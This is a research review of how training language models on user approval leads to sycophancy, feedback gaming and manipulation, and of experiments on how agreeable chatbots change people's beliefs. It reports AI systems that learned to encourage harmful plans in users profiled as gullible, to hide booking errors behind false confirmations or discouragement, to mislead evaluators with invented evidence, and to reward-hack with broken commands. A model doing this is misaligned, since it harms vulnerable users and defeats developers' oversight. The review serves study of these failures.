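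In the first tests, every user gave gameable feedback, meaning that a system could get more positive feedback by misleading or harming the user. Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all conversations, though it behaved badly in some about risky actions and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, the trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

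Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" because the model mostly exploits weaknesses in how users already give feedback. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user. Action advice comes closest to the recommender simulations in which a system gains by changing its user, since the model earned higher ratings by influencing what the user did next. The booking assistant could gain approval without changing what users wanted, because users couldn't see the error message and approved of a false confirmation before they could discover it was false.

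### When only 2% of users give gameable feedback

Many people in a therapy-like conversation would presumably prefer honest advice to encouragement. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with a mix of gameable users, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who rewarded appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the harmful wishes of that group and to behave appropriately with the rest.

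To do this, it needed a way to tell the groups apart. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by G and lowers anyone else's by L. If the chance that a user is gameable is p, encouragement pays on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

If 2% of users are gameable and there is no way to identify them, G would have to be more than 49 times L. With a reliable cue, p is close to 1 for a few users and close to 0 for everyone else, so even a small G is enough.

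The cue was in a short profile, presented as the assistant's memory of the user. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and other users as independent. Selecting the top-rated sixteenth of conversations (6.25%) as thumbs-up examples may also have helped. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to 32% of those examples despite being 2% of users. People who click the feedback button unusually often could have a similarly outsized influence on a real service.

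In follow-up tests, half of the users were gameable and the researchers changed the cues:

- With no profile but clear hints in the user's message, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With only subtle hints, it struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but had no trouble after two.
- With identical opening messages, it had to judge from the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
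- When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, it learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of gullibility.

The result for colour shows that the model needed only a cue that correlated with approval of harmful replies, not an understanding of vulnerability. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the model more careful at first. These follow-ups do not show that such arbitrary or subtle cues would suffice if only 2% of users were gameable.

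### Why filtering and safety training only partly worked

The researchers added standard safety examples to each round of training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could falsely reassure a developer. Those tests often failed to detect the problem anyway. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original, because the tests lacked the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

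Another approach used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the overtly harmful replies, yet the model still learned to produce such replies from the remaining borderline examples. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming success, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking. For example, it might ask whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather, which is much harder to recognise as an attempt to hide an error.

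### How much simulated users can show

No real people took part in these experiments, and the simulated users were probably easier to exploit than real ones. They rated every conversation, and in most tests their profiles or messages revealed how they would react. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users in three of the four settings and was also the main model trained, so the trained model may have exploited quirks of the simulator. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that kept failing and harmful actions that led to good experiences.

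They reply that they set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They argue that the 2% result makes it less important for the average user to be realistic, because the behaviour can emerge even if only a small minority reward harmful replies. People might reward them because they want validation, or because they rate a reply before its consequences appear. Tests on real people would require repeatedly deploying potentially harmful models, which would be expensive and possibly unethical.

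The reply is convincing that such a minority exists. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even 2% would have been 10 million people. The reply is less convincing that training would find them. Real feedback is sparse and noisy, and a small group's preferences could be lost in it, especially if little in their conversations sets them apart. The experiments also used small models from 2024, so they are better evidence of how feedback can train a model to target people than of how current assistants behave.

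### Evaluators who accepted wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the missing evidence about real people. The researchers asked people to judge answers that a model gave before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and did not reveal which version had produced an answer.

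The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models, and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
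|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate. The question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and with invented evidence that people found more convincing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote on the spot. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

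When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less. This suggests that the problem lay in the imperfect reward, not in reinforcement learning generally.

The rise in accepted errors is close to an induced shift in belief, with the model not trained on feedback as the comparison policy. Evaluators judged both versions on the same questions, though no individual saw the same question twice. Their beliefs about whether an answer was correct changed, but nobody tested whether the mistaken beliefs lasted. The three-minute limit also made evaluators dependent on the model's argument, since few people can closely read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) in that time. With more time, they might have caught more errors.

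Williams and colleagues think these results understate what could happen with users. The model had no information about individual evaluators, so it could only learn tricks that worked on people in general, whereas an assistant can adapt to what a user reveals. But the two studies measured different harms. Evaluators who accepted a wrong answer were mistaken about facts, while the simulated therapy users approved of encouragement they had asked for.

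### Models tuned to win an audience

A company might also train a model to compete for an audience's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two messages. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the models to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught them to predict the audience's reasons.

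Another language model then checked the messages for harmful content, and human evaluators validated its judgements. After training, the rate of such content rose on all five measures for Qwen and on four of the five for Llama, even though both models had instructions to stay truthful. The table shows some results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version minus 50%, in percentage points.

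| Model and task | Gain with the audience | Harm measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.93 | Misrepresented products | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, elections | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is accurate for Qwen but amounts to about three more posts in every 100. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but these figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3% and deception by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9% and deception by 14.0%.

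It is also unclear how much the harmful content helped the models win. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% of sales pitches, but Qwen gained only 0.08 points with the audience. Further training alone may have caused some of the increase in harm. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate that effect from the audience's influence.

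When El and Zou tested one of their models on people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain in appeal therefore carried over from simulated customers to real ones, though this result doesn't establish that the false claims caused it, or that anyone bought a product or believed something false about it.

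### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the main case in which a developer has linked harmful changes in a deployed model to users' approval. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It particularly suspected the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

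The checks before launch relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and measured their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The results were good, as one would expect from a model whose training rewarded approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

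The episode is strong evidence that approval ratings can lead a developer to release a model it later regrets, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI described its assessment as early, had changed several things at once, and did not report a comparison with a version trained without those ratings.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. However, optimising for long-term satisfaction can also reward a system for changing its users.

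Other developers have continued to train on users' live responses. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model on how programmers react to it. In a test on users, the retrained model's edits survived in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor warns that models trained this way are especially prone to reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing the job). According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's post, the model learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to ask unnecessary questions to put off making edits.

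These examples show that a model can learn to game the responses of real users as well as simulated ones. They do not show that the model changed anyone's beliefs. Programmers can also check code more easily than most people can check advice about their lives.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval

Training a model on people's preferences can make it more or less sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward replies. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users in 40% of its replies. Training it towards its best-rated replies will increase that share if 60% of them agree with mistaken users, and reduce it if only 20% do.

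Recent measurements suggest that people prefer replies that agree with them, but that the strength of this preference varies between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how far replies in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset of paid workers' judgements and 1.5 points in one designed to capture diverse values from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

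Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter people, partly because many of the agreeable replies were appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, the gap rose to 23.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users, which makes it the closest of the three datasets to thumbs-up data. In the dataset from five countries, by contrast, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. The effect of approval may therefore depend heavily on whose approval a developer collects and how they collect it.

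A model can also be sycophantic before preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. By the end of instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, every score was at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

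This is good evidence against treating preference training as the sole cause. It is less informative about the effect of thumbs-up ratings, because these models' preference training used pairs of replies, not users' approval. Instruction tuning may also pass on the effects of earlier feedback. OpenAI says its example replies come from people or existing models, and an existing model may already have learned to please.

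The studies disagree about whether models give in to users' objections before instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, often abandoned correct answers when a user objected. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour largely absent from base models but present in every model with later training. Base models are hard to test in conversation because they may continue the text by inventing the user's next question, so differences in method could explain the disagreement.

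Replacing users' approval with an AI judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. They chose these values because they were likely to favour sycophantic replies. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising those values produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than playing them down.

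## How agreeable assistants affect beliefs and decisions

Training a language model on user approval can make it more agreeable. Researchers have tested whether this agreement changes users' beliefs by randomly assigning people to models that agree or disagree with them, usually for one short conversation, and questioning them straight afterwards.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March 2026, examined AI advice about disputes with other people. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so far more often than human advisers, whose rate was 39%. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using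 only posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a single reply. The agreeing replies came from GPT-4o's own verdicts on these dilemmas, and the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them to disagree. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. According to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the model had instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

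Afterwards, participants rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference in ratings between the agreeing and disagreeing versions, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
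| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The 95% intervals for the live conversations are 0.81 to 1.26 for feeling in the right and −0.75 to −0.22 for repair. People who had imagined a dilemma also wrote a message to the other person in it. Of those who had read a disagreeing reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one, possibly because the agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

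These differences don't show how much agreement alone changed people, because the comparison model disapproved. An effect of 1 point could mean that agreement raised people's confidence by 1 point, that criticism lowered it by 1 point, or some of each. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes such a condition hard to design, but a group that received no advice would have avoided this problem.

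The change is also harder to call an error in the live conversations. The community had judged the author to be in the wrong in all four imagined dilemmas, but in the third experiment the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody else judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. Lasting effects are unlikely to show up in this group, because the researchers told everyone at the end that the model's stance had been assigned to it and was not a real judgement.

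### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did include a group whose conversations had nothing to do with the topic. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, talked with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers gave the model one of four roles:

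- to validate the participant's view
- to question it and open the participant up to other perspectives
- to discuss gun control with no special instructions
- to talk about owning cats and dogs

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. These effects are small compared with the 9 to 13 points by which models told to persuade people have shifted their agreement. The difference may be partly because there is less room to move, since someone who already rates their support at 90 out of 100 can gain only 10 points.

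Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the model without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. Sources differ on the effect of the disagreeing chatbot. The preprint's abstract says that it made people less extreme and less certain, and Iyer reports that extremity fell by 2.28 points. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports that it reduced neither extremity nor certainty compared with the conversation about pets. The study was still an unreviewed preprint in January 2026, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a later paper on how users evaluate sycophantic assistants, also cites it as a preprint.

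The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which part of sycophancy changes attitudes. Some chatbots supplied facts about the topic, and others only validated the participant or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking to a validating chatbot than after talking to a disagreeing one. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. The design implies about 240 people per group, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of validation on attitudes.

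### Decisions about money, fairness and forecasts

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that is the main evidence against the idea that agreeable assistants entrench people's views. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or what to forecast for the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without any conversation, after talking with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with one told to be more sycophantic.

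The researchers measured polarisation as the gap in average choices between people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose people leaning towards sharing little give £2 on average and people leaning towards sharing a lot give £5, a gap of £3. If conversations with the chatbot change the averages to £2.30 and £4.60, the gap falls to £2.30, so the conversations have depolarised choices.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't. Yet talking to it reduced polarisation by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. Polarisation fell significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and rose significantly in only one. Of 249 researchers who forecast the result, 82.3% expected polarisation to increase.

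The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise supporting arguments than opposing ones. It depolarised choices less than the less sycophantic one, so agreement pushed people towards their first view, but it did not leave them significantly more polarised than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann think the information in the replies outweighed the flattery. For example, a participant who leans towards a risky investment may hear three points in its favour and one against, and the one against may be the only point they had not considered.

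A chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice would also narrow the gap between their choices, so a narrower gap is not always an improvement. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that the advice was useful. In the other tasks, the researchers could show only that people felt more confident in their decisions, and sycophancy might raise confidence without improving the decisions.

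The results for political opinions fit this pattern better than they first seem to. Both studies had a comparison group that had not discussed the topic with a model, and in both, a model without special instructions did not entrench people's views on average. The study of personal conflicts had no such group. Conflicts may still be different, because someone describing an argument with a sister has a reputation at stake and supplies all the facts, whereas people deciding how much to share with a stranger have little to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and other decisions, but their tasks came with a full description that both the participant and the model could use.

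Agreement may do more harm when people need to discover that they are wrong. In a 1960 task by the psychologist Peter Wason, people try to find a hidden rule about numbers and tend to test only examples that fit their current guess. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people do a rule-discovery task with chatbots that gave confirming feedback, disconfirming feedback, or the feedback an unmodified GPT model produced. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that using AI may strengthen the bias towards testing only examples that fit one's guess.

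### Conversations that correct false beliefs

A model can also argue against what the user believes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to change their minds, then answered that evidence over three exchanges. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

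This result suggests that people don't simply accept models that agree with them and dismiss those that don't. It also fits the finding that facts changed political attitudes more than validation did. A model can give the same person facts that support a false belief or facts that undermine it, so which facts it gives may matter more than its tone.

Participants in an experiment talk to the chatbot they are given, but at home they can switch to another. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk with them instead. Participants also judged the agreeable chatbots to be unbiased and the disagreeable ones to be highly biased.

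### Noticing flattery and discounting it

People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it in a questionnaire. In a study for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference. The difference in perceived excitement was only 0.46 standard deviations, so participants were not just reacting to an excited tone.

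Recognising flattery doesn't necessarily protect people from it. In the second conflict experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower if they thought an AI had written it, but the label had no significant effect on how far the reply changed their judgements. The researchers conclude that people were just as susceptible either way, which is somewhat too strong because a sample of 801 could miss a modest difference. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its agreement, and many participants called the agreeing model "objective" or "fair".

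Other evidence suggests that people discount flattery once there is enough of it. Participants in the experiment on decisions found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise a 2026 study by Sun and Wang on self-driving cars, in which agreement without flattery increased trust in the AI but left attitudes to the cars largely unchanged.

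These findings are consistent with the preference for agreement in the other two studies, because the comparisons differ. People preferred a model that agreed with them to one that opposed them, but they did not want an ordinary model to agree even more. Approval may therefore rise with agreement up to a point and then fall. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models are close to that point. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and that sycophancy showed no clear trend over time.

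### From users' ratings back to training

If people rate agreeable replies higher and developers train models on those ratings, training will reward replies that also change people's judgements. Cheng and colleagues argue that this has probably already happened. In their live conversations, participants rated the agreeing model 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again, both on seven-point scales. They also trusted its competence and moral character more, by about 0.4 points each. The table shows which parts of the argument each study measured.

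| Step in the argument | Cheng and colleagues | Rathje and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement changes judgements | Measured, against disapproval | Measured, against an unrelated chat | Measured, but outweighed by information |
| People prefer the more agreeable model | Measured, against disapproval | Measured, against disagreement | Measured, and found the reverse for extra agreement |
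| Training on such preferences makes models more agreeable | Inferred | Not tested | Not tested |
| The retrained model changes people more | Inferred | Not tested | Not tested |

Even the measured preferences are an imperfect guide to the preferences in training data. Participants answered questions about every conversation, but chat service users choose whether to give feedback, and those who do may have different tastes. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's user tests before launch, which suggests that real users can approve of more agreement than participants in the decision experiment did.

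A more serious gap is that the features people enjoy may not be the ones that change their beliefs. The third political experiment suggests that validation makes a conversation enjoyable, while one-sided facts make attitudes more extreme. If so, training on enjoyment could produce a warmer model that still gives balanced information, and it would change attitudes less than the validating chatbots in the experiments did. That depends on how often warm replies also leave out inconvenient facts. In the decision experiment, the chatbot told to be more sycophantic became both more flattering and more one-sided, so warmth and one-sidedness may be hard to separate.

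### Models told to manipulate

Some experiments give the model an explicitly harmful aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to neutral or manipulative chatbots. Participants considered hypothetical decisions, some financial (involving factors such as budgets and product quality) and some emotional (involving pressures such as low self-esteem). Those who talked with a manipulative chatbot were significantly more likely to shift their preferences towards harmful options and away from the best one. Because the choices had no real consequences, participants may have resisted less than they would in real life.

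In the experiment, researchers instruct the model to behave a certain way and measure how that behaviour affects people. Training on feedback determines whether a model adopts the behaviour, how often, and with which users. Researchers need both pieces of information to predict the effect of that training.

For example, suppose training on approval raises the share of conflicts in which a model sides with the user from 50% to 60%. In the live conversations, siding with users instead of disapproving added 1.03 points to their sense of being right on a seven-point scale. If the same effect applies here, training would raise that sense by an average of 0.10 × 1.03, or about 0.1 points. The experiment found an effect ten times as large because it compared a model told always to agree with one told always to disapprove.

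Instructions can also make a model behave in ways that feedback would discourage. Users might quickly reject a chatbot that pushed them towards a bad investment, and training on their approval would then make the behaviour less common. Conversely, feedback might teach a model methods that no researcher thought to put in an instruction.

The imagined dilemmas partly avoid this problem, because the agreeing replies were based on verdicts from GPT-4o, which was already in public use. But the researchers chose dilemmas on which GPT-4o had sided with someone the community thought was wrong, so the experiment shows the effect of such a verdict but not how much users' feedback contributed to it.

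None of these experiments compared a model trained on users' feedback with an otherwise identical one trained without it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares original and retrained models, and separates sycophancy from ordinary mistakes by asking each question with and without a user's wrong answer attached. But the models were retrained to be warmer, without using feedback from users, and the paper measures their answers rather than their effects on people. Wen and colleagues came closer by comparing evaluators' errors before and after RLHF, though the evaluators were checking answers to someone else's questions.

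A direct test would give two copies of one model the same further training, except that only one would receive users' ratings as a reward. Researchers would then randomly assign new people to talk to one copy, the other, or neither, without telling either copy to agree or persuade. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of training on ratings, and comparing each with the third would show whether talking to that copy left people better informed than having no conversation.

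## From single sessions to assistants that remember their users

Most experiments on agreeable assistants end after one conversation. In everyday use, people return to the same assistant for months, and it may keep a record of them. Whether single-session results apply to long-term use depends on what the assistant retains about a user and on whether small shifts in belief add up.

### What an assistant keeps between sessions

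An assistant can carry information about a user forward in several ways, and most of them involve no optimisation on that user's feedback.

| Method | What changes in the next session | Optimises on this user's feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | The model rereads short statements about the user | No |
| Retrieved conversations | The model rereads passages from earlier chats | No |
| Inferred traits | The model reads a guess about the user's personality or politics | No |
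| Retraining on pooled ratings | Everyone gets a changed model | Barely, since one user's ratings count for little |
| Training on one user's ratings | The user gets a version fitted to those ratings | Yes |

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deployed assistants typically personalise by adding information about the user to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the conversation, rather than by changing the model itself.

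Memory alone is not feedback optimisation. Suppose an assistant stores a note that a user was annoyed by criticism of her business plan, and the note leads to a gentler reply about her next plan. The feedback loop is closed, because her response to one reply has affected a later one. But the system hasn't measured whether gentler replies get more approval, or adjusted a policy to get more of it. Memory needn't make the assistant more agreeable either, since the note could equally record that she wants blunt criticism.

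Memory can still help a model trained on user approval to get that approval. In the simulated therapy conversations, the model received a profile presented as its memory of the user. It learned from pooled ratings to encourage harmful wishes when the profile suggested the user would approve.

Kirk and colleagues tested training on individual ratings directly. They went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated replies from various models two years earlier. Their system gave each person a short sequence of learned vectors, which it placed in front of that person's messages. Training adjusted these vectors and the model together to maximise

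α log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)) + (1 − α) log σ(β(r₁′ − r₂′))

The symbols r, σ and β mean the same as in KTO, and r₁ and r₂ are the values of r for the replies the person preferred and rejected, respectively. The second term repeats the calculation with vectors for a generic user, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Participants talked with four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the individually trained model to the original one and to one given a description of them in its prompt. But it did only slightly better than a model trained on everybody's ratings together, so most of the gain came from learning what people like in general. Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The original dataset contains only about 46 two-year-old ratings per person, so this is a weak test of an assistant that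 collects feedback every day. The study also measured what people liked rather than what they believed.

### Whether stored information makes replies more agreeable

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 American students used a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no background, a student's full conversation history, or a memory profile distilled from that history. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

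| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

A profile contains less about a person than the conversations it summarises, yet it had a much larger effect on three of the models, probably because it came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues also suspect that such instructions matter more than the information itself. When the researchers filled the history with factual chats that contained nothing about the user, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because 38% of the students'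 histories made it produce gibberish and the researchers excluded them.

Students did not generally find, however, that political explanations written with their history matched their views better. The match improved only when the model had guessed their politics accurately. When the guess was very accurate, the match was a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when the model made no guess.

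These results cover only the models' replies; nobody measured whether the students' beliefs changed. If agreement had the same effect as in the live conversations about personal conflicts, Gemini's 45-point increase would raise users' sense of being right by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers built the memory profiles themselves because they could not test the memory features of commercial assistants, which may work differently.

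### Trials over days and weeks

Four randomised trials followed people through repeated sessions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had no assigned model, and the rest discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships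 with a model on five consecutive days.

| Trial | Randomised memory? | Beliefs measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | No | None among the main outcomes, which were loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Whether AI is conscious |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | No, the history was reset after every conversation | Certainty about one's own perspective |
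| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Views on the proper use of chatbots, but not on outside matters |

None of the four compared a model that learned from participants' feedback with one that didn't.

Memory by itself made little difference in the British trial. People noticed it, rating the model's apparent memory of them at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 without it, but it did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. It did make them see the model as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (by 3.0 points), and AI as more conscious (by 4.5 points).

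The five-day trial compared a model that read summaries of earlier sessions, one that read a profile from an intake survey, and one that had neither. Participants felt closer to the model and rated it as more competent and useful over the five days, but these changes were no faster with memory than without. After the first session, people in the memory group were less willing to take the model's advice, even though the model had not yet had any summaries to read. That difference must have come from the instructions to personalise or from chance. As in the experiment with the students' profiles, an instruction to personalise can have effects that look as if they come from memory.

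Two findings suggest that memory might matter more over time. The rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster in the memory group, and in a final task that group accepted slightly more of the model's plausible suggestions, though no more of its impossible ones. Both findings are tentative because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these analyses for the number of outcomes they examined. A field study of a stress-management chatbot, *MEM-STRESS* (2026), also reports that users found a version with memory more personal, but this again concerns their opinion of the chatbot.

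The clearest change in belief came from repeated contact with a friendly model. Kirk and colleagues controlled friendliness by adding a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity at different strengths. After four weeks, belief that AI is conscious was 4.9 points higher among people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions than among those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who each had only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant.

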